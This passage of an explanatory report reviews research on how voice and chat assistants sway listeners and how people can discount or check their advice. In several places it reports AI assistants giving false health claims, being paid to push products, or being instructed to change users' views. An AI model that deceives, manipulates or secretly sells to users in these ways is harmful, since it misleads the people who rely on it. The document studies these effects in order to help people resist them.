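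Similarity had a clearer effect on liking. Participants who thought the voice resembled their own found the assistant more attractive, and those who had also chosen the voice found its information more credible. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people trusted an assistant more when its personality suited them. Shared opinions may matter more. In a 1,000-person experiment reported in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants trusted AI models more when the models shared their opinions, while matching personalities had little or no effect. An assistant that always takes Owen's side is therefore probably a greater concern than one that is as chatty as he is.

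### Older adults

In the Chinese city of Panzhihua, Zhong and Ma had 106 people aged 61 to 84 ask a voice assistant scripted health questions. A researcher secretly played its answers from recordings of a synthetic voice. Each person talked to two versions, an ordinary assistant called Xiao Li and a "Doctor Li" with a cartoon doctor's uniform. Both gave the same answers, but people rated Doctor Li's ability at 4.25 out of 5 and Xiao Li's at 3.78. One participant explained, "After all, she graduated from a medical university and has experience." The title lent authority to folk wisdom as well as medicine, since the answers included the traditional belief that lamb and chestnuts should not be eaten together.

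Participants trusted a chatty, encouraging style more than a formal one. Age within the group and living alone made no detectable difference, although only 14 people lived alone. None of them had used a smart speaker before. The researchers did not measure whether anyone followed the advice.

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, asked 140 older Americans to listen to an assistant giving reminders and alerts to a fictional man called Arthur. The synthetic voice and the facts stayed the same, but some people heard kind wording ("I thought a reminder now might be helpful") and others heard blunt wording ("take it out now"). Kind wording made people trust the assistant more and say they would rely on it more. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who heard the kind wording would report more reliance about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if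 wording had no effect. People did not think the kinder assistant was more intelligent, so their greater reliance does not seem to have come from thinking it knew more.

A confident-sounding voice doesn't necessarily change what people plan to do. In *Voice and Choice* (Maxim, Cooks and colleagues, 2025), an on-screen health assistant advised Black American adults aged 45 to 74 about bowel cancer screening. They rated its information slightly more accurate when its synthetic voice was faster and lower-pitched, but they were no more likely to say they would get screened. Their intentions were also the same whether they heard a human voice or a synthetic one that closely matched its pitch and pace.

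There is good evidence that a title and a kind manner increase older people's trust, but these experiments had no young adults for comparison, so they can't show that older people are easier to influence than anyone else. Some older people may be harder to influence. In *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning*, participants found a synthetic voice as easy to understand as a natural one, but they rated descriptions as less accurate when they thought a computer was giving them. The researchers suggest that older adults' negative attitudes to technology may be one reason.

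### Children

In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 143 children aged four to six whether they would ask a familiar voice assistant (Alexa, Siri or Google) or "a child just like you" about things such as how fish breathe underwater. The children then heard an explanation from each and said which they liked. One gave a real explanation, such as that fish take in water through their gills, while the other gave a circular one, such as that fish breathe underwater and don't live on land.

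Most children chose to ask the assistant and also preferred its explanation. On the first question, children chose the assistant about as often when it gave the circular explanation as when it gave the real one. In a second experiment with 167 children, they also preferred the assistant to a classroom teacher.

An experimenter read all the explanations aloud over a video call, so the children were responding to the assistant's name and picture, not its voice. It is also sensible to prefer Alexa to another five-year-old on a question about gills. It is more worrying that a bad explanation did not put them off. This is fairly strong evidence that many young children treat an assistant as an authority on facts, but the researchers did not test whether it could persuade them to want or buy something. The study also had no adult group, and adults might have made some of the same choices.

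### Believing that other people are more easily influenced

People tend to think that media messages influence others more than themselves, a tendency called the third-person effect. *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry and the third-person effect* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-written health misinformation, attributes the effect to self-centred and optimistic biases. People who show it also tend to support regulation and media education, perhaps because they think others need protecting.

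If 80 people in a group of 100 believe they are less easily influenced than the typical member, at least 30 of them are wrong, because no more than 50 can be below the middle. Readers who check the traits above for danger signs will probably see them in a parent or a pupil before they see them in themselves. Owen, for example, worries about his mother, but he himself told a retailer's assistant that she lives alone.

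The same bias can distort questionnaires. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reproduces a scale of persuasion literacy that asks people whether they agree that "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my everyday decisions". Someone who never notices an assistant's constant influence could agree strongly and get a high score. A better self-test uses the researchers' method of writing down an opinion or a choice before talking to the assistant, then comparing it with the one afterwards. The comparison shows the person whether their answer changed, though a change may be reasonable.

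### What a group average says about one person

Suppose researchers found that a certain voice AI moved lonely people's opinions by 6 points out of 100 on average and other people's by 3. Suppose also that individuals varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups. These figures are invented, but the gap (d = 0.3) would be larger than many real ones in this field. If a fifth of people were lonely and the scores followed a bell curve, a town of 1,000 adults would look like this:

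| | Lonely | Not lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 200 | 800 |
| Average change in opinion | 6 points | 3 points |
| People who move more than 15 points | 37 | 92 |

Lonely people are more likely to be swayed a lot (18%, compared with 12% of people who aren't lonely), but about 38% of them are swayed less than the average person who isn't lonely. Of the 129 people who are swayed a lot, 92 are not lonely, so a carer who looked out only for lonely people would miss most of those who needed help.

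A teacher can use a group average to plan a lesson. If many five-year-olds accept a circular explanation from Alexa, it makes sense to talk to the whole class about what a good explanation is, without guessing who needs it. A carer usually has to decide about one person, and what that person does is better evidence than their age or how lonely they are. Owen could ask his mother about the last thing she bought through the assistant and why she picked it. If she says that it was light and had a wide handle, he has little to worry about. If she can only say that Clara recommended it, he has learned more than he could from her age and living alone.

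## Discounting what a voice says before acting on it

A listener who has noticed that a voice is warm or hurried still has to decide how much its advice is worth. Ignoring the advice is easy, but assistants are often right. Discounting means removing any weight the advice gained from how it sounded, leaving only the weight that its source and evidence justify. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from text chatbots, and some of it predates AI assistants.

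### Which ways of resisting suit speech

In 2003, the psychologists Julia Zuwerink Jacks and Kimberly Cameron listed seven ways people resist persuasion, including arguing back, attacking the source and going over the reasons for their own view. A 2015 review by Marieke Fransen, Edith Smit and Peeter Verlegh grouped such strategies into broader types. People can avoid a message, contest it or its source, or strengthen the view they already hold. They can also give more weight to whatever fits that view, though this is not a good habit to practise.

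Avoidance works well with speech because it doesn't require quick thinking. A person can hang up on an AI caller or mute an assistant in a second. They lose very little by hanging up on an unexpected sales call, but someone who avoids every assistant loses the good advice too.

Strengthening one's own view also suits speech, as long as people do it beforehand. A shopper can write "light, wide handle, under £50" before asking about kettles. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives this some support. In chatbot conversations, language models argued for either a true or a false answer to a question. In the first rounds, people's average confidence in their own answers was 90, and the models persuaded them 82% of the time when arguing for the truth and 60% when arguing for a falsehood. In the final rounds, average confidence was only 47, and people accepted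 false answers almost as often as true ones (78% against 81%). The study did not assign confidence levels, however, so confident people may simply have known more. Even they accepted a false answer more often than not, so a prior opinion offers fairly little protection.

A listener can also question the source in advance by finding out who pays for its recommendations. But in the flood-barrier experiment, people who trusted the assistant less were no harder to persuade. Watching for persuasive tactics is also of limited use, because AI replies nearly always contain them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday text conversations with five language models that had not been told to persuade anyone. Of 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique from a standard list. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of replies,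 compared with 23% of popular human answers to the same questions on Reddit. Humans used frightening or upsetting appeals more often, and sometimes used threats and time pressure.

The count is generous because it includes giving a reason as a persuasive technique, and another language model did most of the labelling. Still, it shows why habits learned from dealing with pushy salespeople may fail here. A listener who watches for pressure may hear only reasons, and it would be foolish to reject advice because it contains them.

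Contesting the message itself is the hardest strategy to use on speech, because the voice keeps talking while the listener works out what is wrong with an earlier sentence. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises an influential theory that people weigh arguments carefully only if they are both motivated and able to. Otherwise they rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments. Speech reduces the ability to weigh arguments, even in a motivated listener. But a voice AI is easier to interrupt than a salesperson because the listener needn't worry about offending it. They can ask it to repeat a claim, or pause the conversation and work out their objections in silence.

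### Why arguing back matters most

Counterarguing is worth this effort because the other strategies largely ignore what the voice said. Someone who hangs up or distrusts the company will resist a true claim as firmly as a false one. To counterargue, a listener has to consider the claim itself, and a decent objection is usually easier to find when the claim is weak.

People seem to discount a machine's words less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes the evidence, which comes from text experiments by Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and a co-author, Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were typing to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to move each person towards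 the opposite of their starting view.

People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino thinks people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they don't bother arguing when they believe there is no mind to change. By arguing less, they also miss the chance to remind themselves why they held their view.

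The researchers tested this explanation by changing the conditions. When they told people that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, people argued with the AI more and its advantage over a supposed human shrank. The advantage disappeared when the message was one-way, presumably because people could not argue with a human then either. These tests are more convincing than a correlation between arguing and resisting would be. Tomaino's account gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to tell how much arguing protects a listener.

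An AI notice made no difference in the much larger immigration experiment, which is a reason to doubt that the effect is general. Perhaps people already have arguments about immigration and use them on anybody, whereas few have had to defend a morning run. The effect may also be too small to matter much. In a debate experiment with GPT-4, reported in the magazine Reason, people moved further towards the position of an opponent they believed was an AI. This seems to support Tomaino's finding, but the belief may not have been the cause. People had guessed what their opponent was, and three in four of those who faced the AI guessed correctly, so they may have been responding to differences in how the AI argued.

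A listener can borrow the second of Tomaino's conditions and try to persuade the assistant to change its answer. The listener benefits from coming up with reasons, whether or not the assistant agrees. The business school MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they pushed, the more strongly it defended its first answer. Someone who judges an objection by whether the assistant agrees could therefore give up a sound one.

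A listener's objections are best aimed at the facts a voice presents, since these may account for most of its persuasive effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) compares several versions of an AI that talked people out of conspiracy beliefs in typed conversations. A version limited to short replies used about half as many words, with no reliable loss of effect. Only the version barred from using evidence and reasoned argument did clearly worse, by about 7 points (plausible range 3 to 11).

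The same experiment illustrates a risk of arguing back. The participants started with false beliefs, and the AI made those beliefs more accurate. A participant determined to resist every point would have kept the conspiracy theory. Because arguing strengthens whatever a person already thinks, a listener who has thought of an objection still needs to check whether it is true.

### A chatty assistant with false health advice

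Liao and Sundar's 2026 experiment, reported in *Chat but Verify*, tested both a friendly style and a chance to check claims. The 477 participants were American adults who believed they were trying out a new health assistant called Aida. They all saw a prepared text conversation containing false claims. One was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry's 2026 account for Pennsylvania State University, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

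Half the versions of Aida were chatty. As Век describes, these versions greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and showed their replies letter by letter, as if typing. The other versions did none of this. People who got a chatty version found its information more credible, including its false claims.

The chatty version seemed less cold and mechanical to participants, and this shift went with higher trust, even though they did not think it was more accurate or objective. This makes the effect hard to notice by introspection, because a person can honestly say that friendliness doesn't make the answers more accurate and still believe the friendly version more. The explanation is less certain than the effect, because an earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust from the same 477 people to social presence.

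The researchers also varied people's opportunity to check the information. One group had no way to check. A second saw only a cue, which McVerry describes as a small warning icon and Век as a button that did not work. A third had to click a button and see the verification before going on, and a fourth could click or skip it. The cue had almost no effect. People who checked found the information much less credible and trusted the assistant less.

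The result from the group that had to check matters more, because researchers assigned people to it. In the group that could choose, those who clicked may already have been suspicious. Only 61 of the 122 people given the choice clicked, although the check took only a moment and the subject was their health.

People are probably worse at discounting what they hear in real life. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, while 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so these people may have been somewhat cautious about chatbots or used them for less serious questions.

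The Penn State result has two limits as a model. Every check in the experiment exposed a falsehood, so the result can't show whether checking would restore trust in a correct answer. The button also led straight to the relevant evidence, while listeners outside the experiment have to work out what to look up.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, show how much that second difference matters. They gave 199 people six difficult quiz questions and a text chatbot's answer to each. Three answers were right and three wrong. People could look anywhere they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Checking was a matter of habit, with 82 people consulting ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never doing so. Yet visiting more websites was not clearly linked to answering correctly.

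A diligent person could still go wrong by checking the wrong fact. One question was which country had the most forest per person, and the chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana. Someone who looked up the forest figures would have found that French Guiana did come first. But it is a French territory, not a country, so the correct answer at the time was Suriname.

### Working out what a recommendation is worth

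A recommendation should change a listener's mind only to the extent that the voice is more likely to give it when it is right than when it is wrong. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, which a listener can apply by simple counting.

Suppose a shopper thinks kettle A has a 30% chance of being the best one for them. A neutral assistant recommends A 70% of the time if it is the best and 15% of the time if it isn't. Imagine 1,000 shopping trips like this one:

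1. Kettle A is the best in 300 of them, and the assistant recommends it in 70% of those, which makes 210.
2. Kettle A is not the best in the other 700, and the assistant recommends it in 15% of those, which makes 105.
3. The shopper therefore hears "buy A" on 315 trips, and A is the best on 210 of them. That is 67%.

Suppose a manufacturer pays the assistant to recommend A every time. The shopper hears "buy A" on all 1,000 trips, and A is the best on 300 (30%) of them. The shopper learns nothing from the recommendation, because the assistant would have made it whether or not A was the best.

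The shopper usually doesn't know which kind of assistant they have. If they think the two kinds are equally likely, they can imagine 1,000 trips with each and add up the rows.

| Assistant | "Buy A" when A is the best | "Buy A" when A is not the best | All "buy A" | Chance that A is the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 210 | 105 | 315 | 67% |
| Paid | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Could be either | 510 | 805 | 1,315 | 39% |

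The last figure is lower than most people would guess. The midpoint between 67% and 30% is about 48%, but a paid assistant recommends A much more often than an unpaid one, so hearing "buy A" makes it more likely that the assistant is paid. Of the 1,315 recommendations, 1,000 came from the paid assistant, so a shopper who started with a 50% estimate that the assistant was paid should now raise it to 76%.

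Even a mild suspicion makes a recommendation weaker evidence. If only one assistant in ten were paid to always recommend kettle A, the chance that A is the best would be 57% after an assistant recommended it, ten points lower than if the assistant were known to be neutral. If the assistant recommends a different kettle, it can't be one of the paid ones, and the chance that A is the best falls to 13%.

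This calculation doesn't include the voice. Suppose the neutral assistant sounds warm in 80% of its recommendations, whether or not they are right. The shopper would hear a warm "buy A" on 168 of the trips where A is the best and 84 of those where it isn't. A would still be the best on 67% of the trips with a warm "buy A", because both numbers fall by the same proportion. Warmth also leaves the percentage unchanged for a paid assistant and for one that could be either neutral or paid.

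Tone is evidence only if it varies with accuracy. If a neutral assistant sounded sure of itself in 90% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, it would confidently say "buy A" on 189 trips where A is the best and 63 where it isn't. Hearing the confident tone would then raise the chance that A is the best to 75%. A human expert's voice might work a little like this. With an assistant, the listener would need evidence that tone and accuracy are linked, such as a record of how often its confident answers had been right.

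People give weight to warmth that carries no information. In the quiz experiment, Yazan and colleagues assigned some people a warm chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis, and others a neutral one. Both chatbots answered half the questions wrong. By a rough conversion of the published statistics, a typical participant had about a 35% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and about a 53% chance with the warm one, with a wide margin of error. The estimated effect was almost as large for right answers, though the researchers emphasise the wrong ones because only that difference passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The simpler reading is that warmth made people agree more whether the answer was right or wrong.

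Nobody knows the real percentages for a kitchen assistant, so the results are only as good as the guesses, but they still show which guesses matter. If the neutral assistant recommended the best kettle only 50% of the time instead of 70%, the 67% would fall to 59%. Discovering that the assistant was paid would lower it to 30%, so a shopper with only a couple of minutes should use them to check for payment.

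An independent check helps even more. Suppose the chance is 39% and the shopper then looks at a review site that has no stake in the sale and is as reliable as the neutral assistant. If the site also recommends A, the chance rises to 75%, and if it doesn't, the chance drops to 18%. Asking the same assistant again would help far less, because its second answer depends on the same data and the same payment.

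### Five steps before acting

The steps below order the arguing and checking so that a listener can follow them without thinking fast. The direct tests behind these steps used paper or screens, so any estimate of how well they work against a voice is a judgement.

| Step | What the listener does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause | Stops the voice before it goes on to the next point | Tested elsewhere, on screens |
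| 2. Restate | Writes the claim down in one plain sentence | Inferred from findings on memory |
| 3. Ask for the case against | Thinks of an objection, then asks the assistant for more | Partly tested elsewhere, with written material |
| 4. Check | Looks up one decisive fact somewhere independent | Tested elsewhere, with a text chatbot |
| 5. Decide away | Ends the conversation and decides later | Inferred, partly from a voice experiment |

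Speech leaves listeners little time to think, and pausing before they act restores some of it. In a 2021 experiment at Harvard, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made some people wait for an on-screen AI's suggestion, or commit to their own answer before seeing it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions this way than when the AI simply gave its answer with an explanation. They also liked these arrangements least, which may be why assistants don't come with them. Listeners therefore have to pause on their own, and will probably find it slightly annoying.

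Writing the claim down removes the voice's tone, as restating it flatly does. It also helps with memory, which was worse after speaking than after typing in the Dutch recipe experiment. The written sentence should contain something that could turn out to be false, such as "This kettle weighs 900 grams" rather than "This is the one for you."

The third step has a good precedent in a 1984 study by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. They found that asking people to consider the opposite made them judge evidence less one-sidedly, whereas telling them to be fair did little. The participants came up with the opposing view themselves, so it is better to think of one objection before asking the assistant for any. The request should be neutral, for example "What are the strongest reasons not to buy this?", because a direct challenge may only prompt a firmer defence.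 The answer is a useful list of things to look into, but it comes from the same system as the recommendation.

For the fourth step, a fact is decisive if the listener would change their mind on learning that it was false. For somebody with arthritis who is choosing a kettle, the weight when full is probably decisive, and the boiling time hardly matters. "Elsewhere" means a source with different information and different interests, such as a manufacturer's specification for the weight or a pharmacist for a medicine. Another AI can give a quick second opinion. In the quiz experiment, people who tended to consult other AI tools gave more correct answers. But they did no better on the questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so they may have scored higher because of the sort of people they were.

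The last step is to make the decision after the conversation ends. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, most of the effect of a spoken conversation on political opinions had faded a week later. The test didn't cover purchases or waiting as a defence, but it suggests that a choice made the next day will reflect less of the conversation. If an offer really does expire sooner, a listener who has checked the decisive fact can still hang up and decide within ten minutes.

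The full five-step procedure is for medicines, loans, contracts, large purchases and votes. For a £45 kettle, a list of requirements made beforehand and one check are enough, and a £6 descaler doesn't warrant an evening of research.

Suppose an assistant tells Owen's mother, in its usual kindly voice, that ginger tablets help arthritis as much as her prescription does and that she could try them instead. She says "stop there" and writes "Ginger works as well as my tablets, so I can give them up." The claim looks bolder on paper than it sounded. She first raises her own objection, that the doctor chose the tablets for a reason. Then she asks the assistant for the case against, and it mentions that the evidence for ginger is weaker and that supplements can interact with medicines. Her decision depends on whether she can safely stop the prescription, so she rings the pharmacist. She keeps taking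 her tablets in the meantime and decides after the call, with the assistant switched off.

The pharmacist may tell her that some ginger is fine alongside the tablets. If so, the assistant was partly right, and by following the procedure she has kept the correct part of its advice.

### Rejecting good advice because it was pleasant

People who learn that a warm voice can sway them may overcorrect and treat warmth, or payment, as evidence against the advice. In the kettle calculation, a recommendation from an assistant paid to recommend A leaves the shopper at 30%, where they started. A shopper who drops to 10% because the assistant is pushing A is still being swayed by the sales pitch. Going below 30% would make sense only if companies tended to pay for worse kettles to be recommended, which is possible but needs evidence of its own.

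Researchers call rejecting correct advice underreliance, and the quiz experiment suggests that it can make people miss many right answers. After each question, people rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. Those who doubted the chatbot more were better at rejecting its wrong answers but worse at accepting its right ones. By a rough conversion of the published statistics, a typical participant had about a 15% chance of finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and one standard deviation more doubt raised it to 30%. When the chatbot was right, the same extra doubt cut the chance from 75% to 39%. Overall, more doubt led to fewer right answers, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. The loss would be larger with an assistant that is usually right.

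People gave these ratings after answering, so some may have doubted the chatbot because they had already found a page that contradicted it. This makes it harder to say how much of the loss was due to doubt. Still, general suspicion is evidently not a very good way to pick out the wrong answers. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

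Over-correction is hard to notice because it feels like good judgement. One sign is that the listener's only reasons for rejecting advice are about the speaker. Someone who turns down a recommended kettle because "it's too heavy for her" has judged the kettle, but someone who can say only that "the voice was buttering me up" hasn't yet judged the advice. It also helps to imagine the same words in a dull leaflet from a source with the same interests. If the leaflet would have convinced the listener, the voice put them off; otherwise, the rejection was probably fair.

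A short record shows better than introspection whether a listener is discounting by the right amount. For a month, the listener can write down each piece of advice they accepted or rejected, whether the voice was pleasant, and what one later check showed. They have to check rejected advice too, which people seldom do because nothing later shows them that a kettle they didn't buy was good. The listener is discounting too heavily if eight of ten rejected claims turn out to be true, and too little if most of the accepted claims turn out to be false. Ten or twenty entries can reveal only a strong tendency, and a claim can be true without making the advice right for that person.

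Someone who keeps rejecting sound advice can correct this without becoming more trusting in general, by checking claims before they form an opinion of the voice. If a voice recommends a kettle in a honeyed tone, for example, the tone has no bearing on the kettle's weight, which they can check on the manufacturer's page.

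## Teaching people to resist, and testing whether it worked

Someone who feels ready to resist a persuasive voice after reading about pausing, restating and checking may not do any of these things when they hear one. Researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany developed a course on resisting voice assistants and tried it on 70 students. Afterwards, the students understood more about persuasion and trusted assistants less, but the researchers didn't test whether they could resist an assistant while talking to it. Experiments from 2026 tested shorter lessons and warnings against persuasive AI, some with good results, but only with text chatbots.

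### Where persuasion literacy fits

*Digital interaction literacy model*, by Carolus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), sets out the skills people need to use voice assistants on their own terms. The researchers interviewed experts in fields such as psychology, programming, design and data protection law, then compared the answers with published research, according to *Fit for voice-based AI systems*, a post by bidt, the Bavarian research institute that supports their work. bidt's *Voice-based AI systems* lists the ten skills in three groups.

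| Group | Skills |
|---|---|
| Understanding how assistants work | Knowing how an assistant processes a command, how algorithms can distort its answers, how to phrase commands, and how it learns from data |
| Mindful handling | Privacy literacy, persuasion literacy, coping with frustration and fear, and reflecting on one's own use |
| Skills for particular people | Programming, for those who want to adapt an assistant, and explaining assistants to others, for parents and teachers |

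Persuasion literacy belongs to the second group because people have to apply it while they use an assistant. Someone who understands speech recognition perfectly could still buy whatever product the voice recommends. bidt compares the assistant to a hotel concierge who takes a commission for sending guests to a restaurant. Guests who have known the concierge for years may be slower to complain about the meal.

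Markus and colleagues, who developed the Würzburg course, divide persuasion literacy into two parts. One is persuasion knowledge, which they expect to help people notice an attempt to influence them. The other is an understanding of how and why such attempts work, which they expect to help people resist. The second expectation is doubtful, because experts chose the model's ten skills as useful, but nobody has shown that a person with all ten is harder to sway.

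### Two lessons of 25 minutes

The first module explains why machines seem human. It opens with a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers tend to see characters and motives in a few moving shapes. It then presents the computers-are-social-actors research, applies it to voice assistants, and warns about misplaced trust and self-disclosure. One exercise is about how a male or female voice might affect people's opinion of a satnav. The answer given as correct is that people trust the female voice less to choose the route. This answer now needs a caveat, since the large phone-call experiment found male and female voices about equally persuasive overall.

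The second module covers design features that make assistants seem human, traits that might make a user more susceptible, and strategies for resisting persuasion. Students analyse case studies, work out what an assistant might be trying to achieve, and plan a defence. In one exercise, an assistant recommends a particular cough medicine and then asks about the user's health. The correct answer is that it is trying to target advertising and recommend more products later. Another option, that it is trying to give rounded advice on healthy living, is marked wrong. This is good practice in spotting a commercial motive, but a pharmacist might ask similar questions for the customer's benefit, and the exercise doesn't teach students to tell the two cases apart.

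In April 2024, 36 students took the first module and 34 others took the second. Both groups rated themselves on scales from 1 to 5 before the lesson and immediately after it. In the table, an asterisk marks a change that passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| What students rated | Module 1, before and after | Module 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how assistants persuade | 3.47 to 3.93* | 3.37 to 4.08* |
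| Belief that assistants aim to persuade and sell | 2.75 to 3.21* | 2.98 to 3.73* |
| Trust in how assistants handle personal information | 2.29 to 1.96* | 2.35 to 1.92* |
| Willingness to disclose personal information | 2.38 to 2.19 | 2.43 to 2.40 |
| Feeling of control over their privacy | 2.23 to 2.23 | 2.04 to 2.42* |
| "I don't let voice assistants influence my decisions" | 3.31 to 3.19 | 3.29 to 3.29 |
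| "I can prevent voice assistants from influencing my decisions" | 3.42 to 3.00* | 3.62 to 3.35 |
| "I notice when my decisions are influenced by voice assistants" | 3.31 to 3.08 | 3.00 to 3.44* |

Understanding rose by a d of about 0.6 after the first module and 0.9 after the second, while trust fell by about 0.5 and 0.6. Each figure is the average change divided by how much the change varied between students, so these figures aren't directly comparable with effect sizes from experiments that compare two groups. The trust questions were about personal data, and the study didn't measure whether students trusted an assistant's advice less.

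Willingness to disclose fell marginally after the first module (p = 0.058) and hardly at all after the second. Learning why assistants seem human also did little to make them seem less so. After the first module, students thought of assistants as slightly less intelligent and intentional, but just as warm and lifelike as before. The second module may have made assistants seem a little less sociable and alive, though both changes could be due to chance.

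### When a lesson lowers confidence

Students who took the first module ended it less sure that they could stop an assistant from influencing them. Markus and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that students had an "aha" moment and realised how much an assistant could affect them without their noticing. They also point out that the first module described the danger but taught no defences.

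This explanation is reasonable. Most people think they are harder to influence than others, so a student who drops from 3.4 to 3.0 may have become more realistic. But a student who decides that resistance is hopeless would give the same lower rating, and might then stop trying. To tell realism from discouragement, the researchers would have needed to compare each student's confidence with how well they resisted.

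The second module did teach defences, and after it students felt better able to notice influence but no better able to prevent it. Their agreement that they didn't let assistants sway them stayed at 3.29. Markus and colleagues think resistance depends on experience and practice, so courses may need exercises with realistic assistants. That seems right, because both modules had students read and answer questions on a screen, which gave them no practice at interrupting a pleasant voice.

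### What the students' ratings can show

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of answering the same questions twice in half an hour. Students could also easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for. One item was "I understand that voice assistants can unconsciously appear human", which students had just spent 25 minutes learning in the first module.

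Agreeing with a questionnaire item doesn't always show knowledge. The items on persuasion knowledge included "The aim of voice assistants is to sell products". A student who cynically assumed this of every assistant would get the top score on that item, although not every assistant makes money that way.

The 70 students took part for course credit. Sixty were women, the average age was about 21, and nearly half used voice assistants less than once a month or never. People like Owen's mother, who might use an assistant every day, could respond quite differently. There was no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted until the following week.

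The researchers also counted results with p-values below 0.10 as support for their hypotheses, when the usual threshold is 0.05. Across the two modules, they tested 20 predictions and marked 15 as fully or partly confirmed, but five of those 15 rest entirely on p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. Some of the printed p-values are also too low for an ordinary two-sided test, but fit a test that counts only changes in the expected direction. With two-sided tests and the same correction for multiple comparisons, the fall in willingness to disclose after the first module would not meet even the 0.10 threshold. Markus and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and say they wanted to detect subtle changes, which is a fair reason to report weak results but not to call them confirmed.

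Markus and colleagues also argue that the lessons did more than put students on alert, because each module had its own effects. The ratings for noticing influence support this a little, since they fell after one module and rose after the other. But these were two separate studies, and the researchers did not randomly assign students between the modules. They acknowledge the narrow sample, the lack of follow-up and the reliance on self-ratings. They propose testing trained students with an assistant that confides in them, to see how much the students reveal in return.

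In *Safer interaction with IVAs*, the same group (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested two modules of a privacy course they had developed, one on what the companies behind assistants do with data and another on users' legal rights. One module increased students' concern about the companies and made them intend to use assistants more thoughtfully, while the other gave them a stronger feeling of control. Both raised privacy awareness, lowered trust and made assistants seem less social. The study again measured perceptions and intentions. Trust fell after lessons about data as well as after lessons about persuasion, so perhaps any critical lesson about voice assistants lowers trust in them.

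In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Luxembourg, Xiaowei Chen tested two kinds of anti-phishing training on employees, using a control group for comparison. Chen gave them questionnaires at three points in time and sent them three realistic test attacks. After both kinds of training, employees were more confident and readier to ask for help than before. Of these gains, only the readiness to ask for help after role-playing held up against the control group. Trained employees also reported more of the test attacks. Questionnaires without a control group or test attacks would have exaggerated the gains in confidence and missed the change in behaviour, so the Würzburg course could be better or worse than its ratings suggest.

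### Lessons against adverts and misinformation

Markus and colleagues cite earlier courses that taught people about product placement, sponsored influencer posts and personalised advertising. But knowledge alone may not be enough. In 2011, Esther Rozendaal and colleagues argued that children who know what an advert is for often don't use that knowledge, because they would have to think of it while enjoying the advert. Adults may have the same difficulty during a pleasant conversation.

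Psychologists have tested another method, inoculation, far more often. William McGuire proposed in 1961 that a weakened form of an argument could prepare people for the full version, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which recommends the method for teaching people about AI, cites a review that found that inoculation also made people more resistant to arguments the treatment had not covered. If that holds for voices, practice in resisting a hurried salesman might also help people resist a warm one. The method can be used on a large scale. One field experiment reached about 5.4 million YouTube users with 90-second videos about manipulation.

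Training may just make people more suspicious, as practice at recognising AI voices did. To separate suspicion from better judgement, researchers use signal detection analysis, which compares people's responses to true and false items. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* applies it to a game in which players play someone who spreads misinformation. Players became more inclined to call items false, but got little or no better at telling true items from false ones. An earlier reanalysis of five inoculation experiments had the same result.

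Reviews of many experiments are more encouraging. Across the 42 studies combined in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, people found false information less credible after inoculation (d of 0.36) and true information slightly more credible (d of 0.20). General suspicion can't explain the second result. But *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a much smaller benefit from a lesson on judging accuracy. It made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action (about 0.11), but no better at judging true statements for delay or any statements in favour of action.

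Inoculation probably improves judgement a little, but some of its apparent benefit is likely extra suspicion. Most of this research used headlines, posts and other fixed items. The results may not apply to voice AIs, which can change their approach when a listener objects.

### Tests against a persuasive AI

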